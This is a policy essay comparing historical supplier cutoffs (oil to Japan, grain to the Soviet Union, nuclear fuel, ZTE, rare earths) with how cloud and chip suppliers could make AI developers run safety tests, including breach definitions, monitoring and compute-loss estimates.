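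The two disputes can't show whether the size of the loss or the ease of complying mattered more in June, because both changed between the disputes. A better comparison would be an export order that demanded something Anthropic deeply opposed, or a Pentagon threat over an easy software fix. Both cutoffs also came from the US government, which has legal powers that an ordinary customer lacks. A bank or hospital chain that stopped buying Claude couldn't order other companies to stop using it, and losing the Pentagon's contract alone would have put very little pressure on Anthropic.

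Other developers may have changed their conduct without being cut off themselves. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July. OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose its best models for 18 days, which would have made the government's demands more believable. But OpenAI might have accepted a preview anyway, and the timing alone doesn't show whether the cutoff influenced its decision.

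## When suppliers of essential goods have cut off a customer

Anthropic lost sales in both of its 2026 disputes with the US government, but it kept its compute. Losing a supplier can do more damage than losing a customer, because a company that can't get an essential part may have to stop production.

Suppose a phone maker builds 100,000 phones a month, each with a $30 modem chip, and sells them for $300 each. If the only maker of that chip stops deliveries, the phone maker can't build $30 million worth of phones a month because it lacks $3 million worth of chips.

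Nothing changes at first, because the phone maker has chips in its warehouse. If s is its stock, c the number of chips it uses each month and m the number it can still buy elsewhere each month, the stock lasts

s / (c − m)

months. A stock of 200,000 chips lasts two months if nobody else sells them, and four months if another seller can provide 50,000 a month. After that, production falls to the fraction m/c of its normal level. Suppose a month of normal production earns the company V, and full replacement takes T months. Then D, the loss after replacement, is

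V × (1 − m/c) × (T − s / (c − m)),

or close to zero if replacement arrives before the stock runs out. If V is $10 million and T is eight months, the company loses $60 million with no other seller and $20 million with the partial one. Half the usual supply reduces the loss by two-thirds because it also makes the stock last longer.

A target can refuse the sender's demand if it expects to find replacements before its stock runs out. It knows roughly when the stock will run out, so if it doesn't expect to find replacements, it has to act before then.

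The effects of cutting off a customer can outlast the cutoff. Australian barley growers went back to Chinese buyers as soon as China let them, but a manufacturer whose factory has stood idle because it couldn't get one chip has a reason to pay for a second source or develop its own chip, even after deliveries resume. A supplier that carries out its threat may therefore have less leverage next time if the target can build its own supply, though several of the targets below could not.

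### Oil and Japan, 1941

In 1941 Japan was four years into a war with China and depended on the United States for about 80% of its oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*. It had few other sources of fuel. A programme to make liquid fuel from coal had failed, as Financial History (2020) notes, and talks to get more oil from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, had ended without a deal.

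The United States increased the pressure slowly, so Japan had more than a year's warning. The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940 but kept selling it some kinds of oil. According to a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Americans' attitudes to Japan hardened after it made a pact with Germany and Italy, and stronger measures did not have enough support until then.

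In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, then a French colony. President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on 26 July. Japan then needed a licence to pay for each shipment, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* (2013). The United States embargoed oil on 1 August. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost nearly 90% of its imported oil, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

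That left Japan dependent on its oil stocks. *Embargo on Oil*, a newspaper report from that August in Papers Past, gives the US Navy secretary's estimate that Japan had enough oil for 14 to 16 months. JACAR, an archive of Japanese government records, describes a growing belief in the army that Japan was in danger of running out. On 12 September the war minister told students to save fuel.

The American terms were clear. According to the historical atlas Omniatlas' *Eve of Pearl Harbor*, Japan had rejected a US-sponsored plan before the freeze that called for it to withdraw from most of China and Indochina, and it later rejected the final US terms. It attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, a little over four months after the oil embargo and about ten months before its stocks would have run out by the lower American estimate. Its forces then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

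In the earlier inequality, D and p were both very large, but so was K, because complying meant giving up what Japan had fought for since 1937. The inequality also assumes that the target can only comply or resist, but Japan could also seize oil fields by force. The embargo may not have been the only cause of the war, since Japanese admirals had wanted those fields for years, but it gave them a deadline, because waiting would have left the navy with less fuel every month. A company can't seize what it needs by force, but it might take risks it would otherwise avoid, such as smuggling, if a cutoff threatened its survival and it found the terms unacceptable.

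### Grain and the Soviet Union, 1980

The Soviet Union bought foreign grain largely to feed its livestock. In the autumn of 1979 the United States agreed to sell it up to 25 million tons over the following year. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled 17 million tons of the sales on 4 January 1980. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981), he let the other 8 million go ahead because he thought an earlier agreement obliged him to. The CIA wrote in *USSR: Adjusting to the US Grain Embargo* that no other Western economic measure at the time shocked the Soviet Union as much.

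The other big exporters could have made the embargo much more effective. Representatives of Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Economic Community met in Washington on 12 January, and all except Argentina agreed not to replace the missing grain. Argentina sold the Soviet Union much more than before and profited openly. Despite the agreement, the European Community expanded its sales within a month and Canada's rose by about 50% in 1980, according to the Heritage Foundation.

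The Soviet Union replaced about 15 million of the 17 million embargoed tons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians*. Some came from Argentina and other producers. The rest was grain that the Soviet Union would otherwise have exported to its Eastern European allies, who could buy from the West instead. Counting the 8 million tons that Carter allowed, the Soviet Union had about 23 million of the 25 million tons it had planned to buy.

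Soviet grain stocks covered much of the remaining gap. *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports* (Zeimetz, 1987), a study for the US Department of Agriculture, found little short-term effect on Soviet livestock farming, because the country had stored grain and could buy grain, oilseeds and animal products elsewhere. Grain is easy to replace, since cattle can eat Argentine maize as well as American maize, but a phone designed for one company's modem chip usually won't work with another's.

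President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, after just over 15 months, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan. American farmers and international bankers had argued that it was hurting the United States rather than the Soviet Union. Withdrawing those troops was also a very large concession to expect in return for animal feed.

American farmers seem to have lost some of their market because of the embargo. The US share of Soviet grain and oilseed imports fell at once and was still below its earlier level when Zeimetz wrote. Zeimetz also reports that the Soviets reconsidered their growing dependence on imported grain, but lists several reasons besides the embargo, including a shortage of foreign currency. farmdoc daily (2018), an agricultural economics publication, points out that the United States had already restricted soybean exports in 1973 and grain sales to the Soviet Union in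 1974 and 1975. It says the four episodes together probably did more damage than any one would have alone. A buyer can treat one interruption as an accident, but four in seven years give it good reason to look for other suppliers.

### Nuclear supply to South Korea and India

The closest historical parallel to enforcing an AI safety norm is the trade in nuclear technology. Suppliers wanted their customers to generate electricity without making weapons, and to let inspectors confirm it. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The United States responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). Canada also demanded stronger safeguards from countries that bought its reactors.

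South Korea wanted one of those reactors and planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and a country can put that plutonium into new fuel or a bomb. President Park Chung Hee had authorised work on nuclear weapons technology in late 1974, according to a CIA report described by the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation.

Canada demanded that South Korea ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Korean parliament ratified it in March 1975 (The Korea Times, 2008). Canada's demand seems to have been decisive, since the Korean foreign minister had first raised the possibility of ratifying during a visit to Ottawa, as a way to get the reactor. Canada also demanded an assurance that South Korea wouldn't build the reprocessing plant.

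The United States also opposed the plant, and it could restrict what South Korea did with used fuel from American reactors. Lodal and Elliott, two officials on the National Security Council staff, wrote in a memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that if South Korea couldn't reprocess fuel from either its American or its future Canadian reactors, it might put off the plant without further pressure.

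South Korea also wanted assurances, and in December 1975 it asked what nuclear help Washington would give if it cancelled the French deal, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Washington would send experts only after South Korea had decided to cancel. According to a January 1976 cable published by the National Security Archive, a Korean official worried that the American delegation would arrive on 22 January, only four days before the deadline for signing the Canadian contract. The official also said that a Korean minister now accepted that reprocessing would be too expensive.

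South Korea postponed the plant indefinitely and signed the Canadian contract on 26 January, a little over a year after Park had authorised the weapons work. This was a real change in conduct, but the weapons programme continued until Park suspended it in December 1976, under heavy American pressure. A sender that stopped monitoring South Korea when the French talks ended would have missed nearly a year of weapons work.

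The suppliers succeeded partly because South Korea had no other supplier to turn to. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that the French government cooperated with the United States and Canada, even though a French company stood to lose the sale. Lodal and Elliott had wondered who would reimburse the French for $4 million in development costs. South Korea also got its reactor in return.

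By Pape's standard, the outcome in South Korea is hard to attribute to nuclear supply alone. American troops were defending the country against the North, so its government had much more to lose than fuel and reactors. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, an introduction to the declassified documents, describes the case as a successful effort to restrain an ally. An ally that depends on its supplier for defence has far more reason to comply than an ordinary customer. Canada's treaty condition is better evidence of what a supplier can achieve by refusing to sell, because Canada had little else to threaten.

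India was harder to pressure. Its Tarapur power station, near Bombay, ran on enriched uranium that the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply until 1993. A 1978 US law required buyers of nuclear exports to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection, and India refused. In 1980 the US Senate held hearings on two pending applications to send about 38 tons of fuel to Tarapur.

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over the fuel deliveries to India, as India's foreign minister told the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 1982). The first French fuel arrived in May 1983. France therefore differed greatly from Argentina, the replacement supplier in 1980, because the United States had arranged for France to step in.

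The arrangement let the United States stop supplying India without giving up all its influence. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal argument from a group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, describes France as the United States' delegate under the 1963 agreement. The United States and India were arguing about controls on Tarapur's used fuel. The group wanted the United States to have France suspend deliveries until India promised to meet its obligations. It wanted this done soon, because there would be no deliveries left to suspend after 1993. In general, a supplier can threaten to cut off a customer only while it is still supplying that customer with something.

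France stopped supplying India with uranium when the agreement ended. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that some Indian officials saw the decision as a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India didn't sign, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, India developed its nuclear industry with little outside help until 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its rule against supplying countries outside the treaty.

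India waited 34 years for normal nuclear trade and kept its weapons. The restrictions probably limited its civilian nuclear power, because India has little uranium and needed imports for a large expansion, but they didn't get it to accept the norm. India had already tested a device when its suppliers tightened their terms, so K was much higher than for South Korea, which only had to cancel a contract. India also had no American troops that the United States could threaten to withdraw.

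### ZTE, 2018

The clearest case of suppliers cutting off a company is ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting American goods to Iran, obstructing justice and lying to investigators. It paid $892 million in penalties. The Commerce Department also banned ZTE from receiving American exports for seven years, but suspended the ban as long as the company kept to the settlement.

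ZTE told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, the employees responsible, but it had paid them bonuses instead. The Commerce Department activated the ban, known as a denial order, on 15 April 2018.

ZTE bought processors from Qualcomm and Intel, and optical components from companies such as Lumentum, according to BNN Bloomberg. Fortune (2018) reported that ZTE couldn't make its products without American parts and that its inventory ran out. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced that its major operating activities "have ceased" (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World’s Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). ZTE had a few weeks of parts, compared with the more than a year of oil that Japan had when its supply stopped.

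The order was meant to last seven years. Four days after ZTE's announcement, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get the company "back into business, fast", because too many people in China were losing their jobs. In June the Commerce Department agreed to release ZTE if it met several conditions, which U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018) and the legal publisher JD Supra describe. ZTE had to:

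- pay a fine of $1 billion;
- put another $400 million in escrow, in a US bank account from which the department could take the money if ZTE broke the agreement;
- replace its whole board and senior leadership;
- pay for a compliance coordinator and team, chosen by the department and answerable to it, for ten years;
- submit nine audits of its compliance with US export law;
- accept a new ten-year ban, which the department suspended but could activate after another violation.

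ZTE would get the escrow money back after ten years without a violation (Malay Mail, 2018). The department lifted the ban on 13 July (Thompson Hine, 2018), 89 days after imposing it. In August it appointed Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, as coordinator and gave him access across the company (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018). The department put the total penalty at $1.761 billion, including $361 million from the 2017 settlement (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018).

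The conditions for restoring ZTE's supply were much better than most of those in the earlier cases. They specified what ZTE had to pay and whom it had to dismiss, and they placed a monitor inside the company to check what happened afterwards. The escrow and the suspended ban gave ZTE a reason to keep complying once it had its parts back. A similar monitor at an AI developer could find out whether the developer had tested a model.

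The best evidence on whether ZTE changed is a court order, *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022). The court had supervised ZTE separately, with its own monitor, since the company's guilty plea. The judge wrote that ZTE's export compliance programme had been practically nonexistent in 2017 and had improved considerably. But he added that "the company only cleaned up its act after getting caught again", when the Commerce Department forced it to. He also noted that the executives who had to leave had chosen their own successors.

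The improvement was uneven. Around March 2021 ZTE began to cooperate less with the court's monitor, who then reported that some subsidiaries had no compliance programme and that the company hadn't corrected improper exports. The judge also held ZTE responsible for its part in a visa fraud scheme at a laboratory in New Jersey. ZTE had already served the maximum five years of probation and paid the maximum fine, so the court had few penalties left. Its probation ended with the ruling in March 2022, as Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling* reported.

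The Commerce Department's ten-year agreement with ZTE remained in force. In December 2025, *China’s ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025) reported that the department was reviewing whether alleged bribery by ZTE had violated the agreement, and that the ban could return. Seven years after a cutoff had almost destroyed it, ZTE was still buying chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. It had strong reason to stop depending on American chips but hadn't managed to. Huawei, a larger Chinese company, went much further in developing its own chips.

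Trump's intervention makes the case harder to interpret. He was negotiating a trade deal with China at the time, and Fortune reported that Kevin Wolf, the former official who had started the case against ZTE, told the Financial Times he was "speechless" at the president's message. Without the intervention, the department might have kept the ban in place until ZTE collapsed. The violations would then have stopped because the company no longer existed, and no one would have learned whether it could reform.

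The ban gave ZTE a strong reason to accept almost any terms. The terms it got may have been more lenient than the Commerce Department would otherwise have offered. Some members of Congress thought so, and the Senate planned a vote on blocking the settlement. The next Chinese company to face a denial order could reasonably hope that its government would bargain to get the order lifted, which lowers p. Losing an essential input can force a company to shut down within weeks, so a sender that wants to change the company's conduct needs to have its release condition ready before the company's stock runs out. The Commerce Department agreed on its conditions only after ZTE had stopped operating.

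### Rare earths, 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use some of them to make the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missile guidance systems. In 2010 China mined well over 90% of the world's supply.

That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near islands claimed by both countries. Traders soon reported that China's rare earth shipments to Japan had stopped. Japan released the captain later that month but didn't give up its claim to the islands, so China obtained at most his release.

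It is uncertain how much the rare earths contributed to the release. China denied imposing an embargo, and it had already cut its export quotas for all countries that summer. It was also pressuring Japan in other ways, including by suspending high-level contacts. Because China never admitted to a cutoff, it never stated a demand that outsiders could compare with the result.

China acted much more openly in the second episode. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. On 9 October it announced broader rules. A foreign company would need China's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). This would have given China some control over trade between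 other countries, much as US export rules give the United States. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software.

The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October rules, and the United States reportedly delayed its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended US export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted list (Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025)). Average US tariffs on Chinese goods were to fall from 57% to 47%, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

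So China obtained lower tariffs and a delay within about three weeks of announcing the broader rules, and it kept the April licences. But besides giving up the October rules, it suspended a December 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. It also dropped an extra 24% tariff on American goods and agreed to resume buying American soybeans. The United States was making threats too, so it's hard to say how much of the result came from the rare earth rules. Trump also said Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips would still not be available to China.

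Licences let a supplier adjust pressure without announcing a new cutoff. Chinese rare-earth exports had fallen for three months in a row before the truce, then rose by 75% between September and October. A year later, American officials were still pressing China to keep its promises on critical minerals. A former US official told The National that some people in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered" (*China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026).

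In November 2026 the two countries extended the truce, but only until 10 January 2027. China separately extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months, until 27 January. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), general licensing requirements and a prohibition on exports to the US military remain. Short extensions suit a supplier that wants to keep the threat of a cutoff in place during negotiations, but they also give buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

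Other countries have had since 2010 to build their own supply of rare earths, and they have made much more progress in mining than in refining. In 2024, China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and produced 91% of the refined output, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The National. A new mine outside China may therefore still have to send its ore to a Chinese refinery.

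Price explains some of the delay. Rare earths became very expensive after 2010, and investors paid for new mines. Japan lent money to Lynas, an Australian company that refines its ore in Malaysia. The Mountain Pass mine in California also reopened, but Chinese exports recovered, prices fell and the mine's owner went bankrupt in 2015. A supplier can therefore weaken its rivals by selling again. In 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest in the mine's new owner, MP Materials, and to guarantee it a minimum price for its output in case prices collapsed again.

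The same problem exists for other minerals. China produced 99% of the world's gallium in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) predicted that Western alternatives would take years to produce much. By the formula for D, a buyer that needs several years to replace an input would have to stockpile an impractical amount to avoid any loss.

### The cases compared

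The table lists the South Korean and Indian cases separately, and does the same for the two rare-earth episodes. The cases were chosen for contrast rather than sampled, so the share that succeeded doesn't show how often supplier cutoffs succeed in general.

| Case | Dependence on the sender | Outside supply | Clarity of the demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, oil, 1941 | About 80% of oil imports | Almost none | Clear, but unacceptable to Japan | War in a little over four months |
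| Soviet Union, grain, 1980 | Moderate, with stocks at home | Plentiful, mainly from Argentina | General aim of withdrawal from Afghanistan | No withdrawal, embargo lifted after 15 months |
| South Korea, nuclear technology, 1975–76 | High, including for defence | None, because France cooperated | Clear | Plant shelved in January 1976, weapons programme suspended that December |
| India, nuclear fuel, from the late 1970s | High at Tarapur, lower elsewhere | France, at the sender's suggestion | Clear | India kept its weapons and regained trade in 2008 |
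| ZTE, American parts, 2018 | Nearly total | None in time | No release condition at first, then very precise | Complied, with release after 89 days and uneven conduct later |
| Japan, rare earths, 2010 | Very high | Little | Never stated | Captain released, for uncertain reasons |
| United States, rare earths, 2025 | Very high for refined metals | Little refining outside China | Settled in negotiations | Lower tariffs and a delayed US rule, about seven months after the first controls |

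## How a compute supplier could cut off an AI developer

A compute supplier that wants an AI developer to run a safety test can settle the procedure for a cutoff in advance. The supplier would define the breach, find evidence of it, notify the developer, suspend capacity, check that the breach has been remedied and restore service. By contrast, when the Commerce Department stopped ZTE's supply of parts in 2018, it hadn't yet decided what ZTE would have to do to get them back.

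Much of the thinking about these steps comes from proposals to governments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that US cloud providers check the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks check theirs, and refuse those the government considers dangerous. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four jobs for providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by limiting compute. In both proposals the provider acts mainly for a regulator, but the second also suggests that providers could write safety requirements into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law.

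A chip maker and a cloud provider can do different things at each step.

| Step | Chip maker | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Define the breach | Puts conditions in its sales contracts, often with a cloud company and not the developer | Puts conditions in the developer's own contract |
| Find evidence | Sees orders and deliveries | Sees chip-hours, power use and network traffic, but normally not code or data |
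| Give notice | Warns that it will refuse the next order | Starts the notice period in the contract |
| Suspend capacity | Stops new deliveries, while installed chips keep running | Reduces or stops running work |
| Check the remedy | Relies on documents or an inspector | Relies on the same, plus its usage records |
| Restore service | Returns the developer to its delivery schedule | Reconnects the machines, if it still has them free |

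A chip maker may also have trouble cutting off a developer that rents chips from a cloud company. Nvidia sells chips to SpaceX, which rents them to Anthropic. To cut off Anthropic alone, Nvidia would have to stop supplying any cloud company that served Anthropic, which is a secondary exclusion. A cloud provider can cut Anthropic off directly by closing its account.

### Defining a breach that a supplier can see

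Egan and Heim proposed a threshold based on the total number of calculations a customer performs. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total from their invoices. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set such a threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of that size would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. At that rate, a data centre with 220,000 similar chips would cross the threshold in about 25 days. A provider would almost certainly notice a customer using that much computing power.

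President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act still presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that neither the EU, the US nor the UK has set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

The six-week test for cyberattack abilities is harder to enforce than a compute threshold. A developer breaks that norm by skipping the test, and a released model uses chips in the same way whether or not evaluators tested it first. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider currently can't verify that a customer ran a particular evaluation without direct access to the customer's code and data.

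A supplier could get around this by defining the breach as a missing document. The contract might require the developer to send the outside evaluator's report before it releases any major model. Releases are public, so the supplier would only have to notice that a model was on sale and that no report had arrived. Heim and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for training, in which the provider withholds capacity for a large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Both arrangements make the developer, rather than the supplier, responsible for producing the evidence.

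This wouldn't work as well for a model that the developer uses only inside the company, because the supplier might never learn that the model existed.

### What a provider can find out

Cloud providers know a good deal about their customers' work without reading any of it. They record which chips a customer has rented and for how long, how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them. Some also record how heavily each chip is used. Training a very large model is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with each other in regular ways and send little to the internet.

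Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite one that was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Even that error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs that customers should have reported, and a classifier judges 95% of each kind correctly. It will find 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of its flags will be correct. A provider could reasonably ask a customer to explain a flagged job, but suspending service because of the flag alone would be reckless.

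The accuracy would probably be lower in practice. The researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers trying to disguise their work.

Know-your-customer rules would give the provider a different kind of evidence. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer seeking enough compute to train a leading model would have to name its directors and real owners and state its plans. The provider would check the names against government registries, then watch for changes, such as a customer that had said it would run existing models but seemed to be training a new one. It would report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim concede that providers would find it difficult to verify customers' stated plans. Some providers sell services designed so that they can't look at a customer's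 data.

Identity checks matter less for a company as well known as Anthropic than for front companies, or for a developer that splits its work among several providers to stay below a threshold. Some US bank customers have similarly broken large deposits into smaller ones because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to share information so that they can spot developers who split their work, although competition law may restrict what providers can tell each other. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers should also measure how fast a customer is using compute, because a developer that does only part of its training with one provider will still use that provider's chips at an unusual rate.

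According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirement for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. A cloud provider has at least as much reason as a bank does to overlook a good customer's behaviour, so a know-your-customer rule would probably need penalties for providers.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training very large models, partly because US chip export controls didn't cover rented compute. In April 2026 Ansari still classed know-your-customer checks as "near-term" rather than ready to use, because a customer refused by one provider can go to another.

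Chip makers have even less information once a chip has left the factory. Ansari describes a way to estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to respond to a signal from servers in known locations. This could reveal smuggling, but a chip maker can't tell from a chip's location whether its user tested a model.

### Giving notice and suspending capacity

Anthropic's main cloud contracts already have something like a notice step. *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026), which draws on the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Amazon could use this exception to enforce the six-week test only if the contract treated a failure to test as a serious breach. If Amazon cut Anthropic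 off without such a term, it would breach the contract itself, and Anthropic could sue. The public accounts of these contracts don't mention a duty to test models.

Heim and colleagues call closing a developer's account highly feasible, and cloud companies routinely close the accounts of customers who don't pay or who break their terms. The companies can't yet block one model without interrupting the customer's other work, because they would have to see the customer's code or data to know which model was running.

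Before cutting off a developer entirely, a provider could stop a single suspicious job, reduce the developer's capacity or charge it a fine. These milder measures spare the developer's customers, who did nothing wrong. If Amazon shut down everything Anthropic runs on its machines, hospitals and banks that use Claude could lose service the same day.

Suspending only the machines the developer uses for training might not stop the training. The provider could often identify those machines, but the developer could then move its training to machines that had been serving customers. Once the provider has decided how much capacity to suspend, the developer can choose which work to give up.

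None of these measures affects chips in the developer's own data centres. Anthropic has a plan, "Anthropic Direct", to lease whole data centres from partners. If it goes ahead on the planned scale, a suspension by a cloud provider will affect a smaller part of Anthropic's work.

### Checking the remedy and restoring service

For the six-week test, checking the remedy could be as simple as calling the evaluator. It would be harder to confirm that a developer had removed dangerous material from its training data or improved its security. Ansari notes that inspectors can already visit data centres, but inspections are labour-intensive and don't provide continuous monitoring.

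A chip could also use "confidential computing" to produce a signed record that a certain program ran, without revealing the program's data. Heim and colleagues hoped that developers could use this to prove that they had run a particular evaluation. Ansari thinks it needs more research before regulators could rely on it. Current versions on AI chips suit small tasks that run on one chip, while developers train leading models on thousands. Developers might therefore be able to prove short evaluations sooner than whole training runs.

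The provider can reconnect a customer quickly, but only if it hasn't rented the machines to someone else in the meantime. A developer that expects its machines to be rented out has less reason to comply, since *a*, the chance that compliance ends the matter, will be low.

SpaceX's lease to Anthropic is due to bring in about $3.1 billion a month, so leaving the machines idle during a six-week test would cost SpaceX more than $4 billion. A supplier's contract could prevent this kind of loss by requiring the developer to keep paying while its access is suspended for breach. The supplier could then afford to carry out its threat and keep the machines idle until the developer complied.

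### How much compute a developer would lose

Suppose a supplier provides 30% of a developer's capacity and stops without warning, and the developer replaces it at an even pace over nine months. The shortage starts at 30% and falls steadily to zero, so it averages 15% over the nine months. The developer loses

0.30 × 9 ÷ 2 = 1.35

months of its total compute. In general, if s is the share lost and T the number of months needed to replace it, the loss is s × T ÷ 2.

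| Share of capacity lost | Replaced over 3 months | Replaced over 9 months | Replaced over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 months | 0.45 months | 0.9 months |
| 30% | 0.45 months | 1.35 months | 2.7 months |
| 50% | 0.75 months | 2.25 months | 4.5 months |

A developer that protected its paying customers would have to take the whole 1.35-month loss out of its research. If research uses about two-thirds of its compute, as at Anthropic, its research compute would fall by nearly half at first, and it would lose about two months' worth of research over the nine months. That could let a rival release a better model first.

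Notice makes the loss much smaller. A manufacturer can live off its stock of parts for a while, but a developer can't store rented computing time, so the notice period serves the same purpose. If the supplier gives three months' notice, the developer can replace a third of the missing capacity before the machines stop. It then starts with a shortage of 20% and needs six more months to close it, so it loses 0.20 × 6 ÷ 2 = 0.6 months of compute, less than half as much as before. With N months of notice, the loss is

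s × (T − N)² ÷ (2T),

or zero if N is at least as long as T. A supplier therefore has to choose between giving the developer time to comply and giving it time to leave.

Replacement takes longer when compute is scarce. Suppose the developer needs 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and 100 megawatts become available across the market each month. If the developer can get a third of the new capacity, replacement takes nine months. If other developers have already reserved half of the new capacity and it gets a third of the rest, replacement takes 18 months and the developer loses twice as much compute. The developer may also have to wait for the first machines to arrive. A four-month wait before a nine-month replacement would raise the loss in the original example by 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 months, to 2.55 months.

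The evidence on replacement times is mixed. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reported that Google agreed in October 2025 to give Anthropic well over a gigawatt of capacity during 2026, so some of it was probably many months away. SpaceX, by contrast, could offer Anthropic more than 300 megawatts within a month because it had an underused data centre. But a developer can't count on finding an underused data centre. According to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*, SpaceX's took 122 days to build, which Elon Musk's team regarded as an achievement.

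When compute is scarce, the supplier also loses less money by cutting off a developer, because another customer will take the machines. Scarcity makes the threat more painful and more believable, but it also gives the developer more reason to suspect that the supplier just wants the capacity for someone else.

A chip maker's refusal to sell takes longer to harm a developer. Suppose a developer plans to double its compute over a year through steady deliveries, and the deliveries stop. It keeps the compute it already has but falls further behind its plan each month. After three months, its total shortfall is about 0.4 months of its original compute, compared with 0.75 for the developer that lost 30% of its cloud capacity without notice. After about five months, the chip maker's refusal has caused the larger shortfall. If the developer can't buy other chips, the shortfall reaches six months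 of its original compute after a year.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 Elon Musk publicly claimed the right to take compute away from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, over safety. His company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI, had just agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. xAI had built Colossus 1 to train its own model, Grok, but Grok had too few users to use its full capacity. Anthropic badly needed the machines because its revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when it had planned for tenfold growth.

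Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" three months earlier, but he now wrote on X that he had spent time with its senior staff and was impressed. He said SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity, but that it reserved the right "to reclaim the compute" if their AI harmed humanity.

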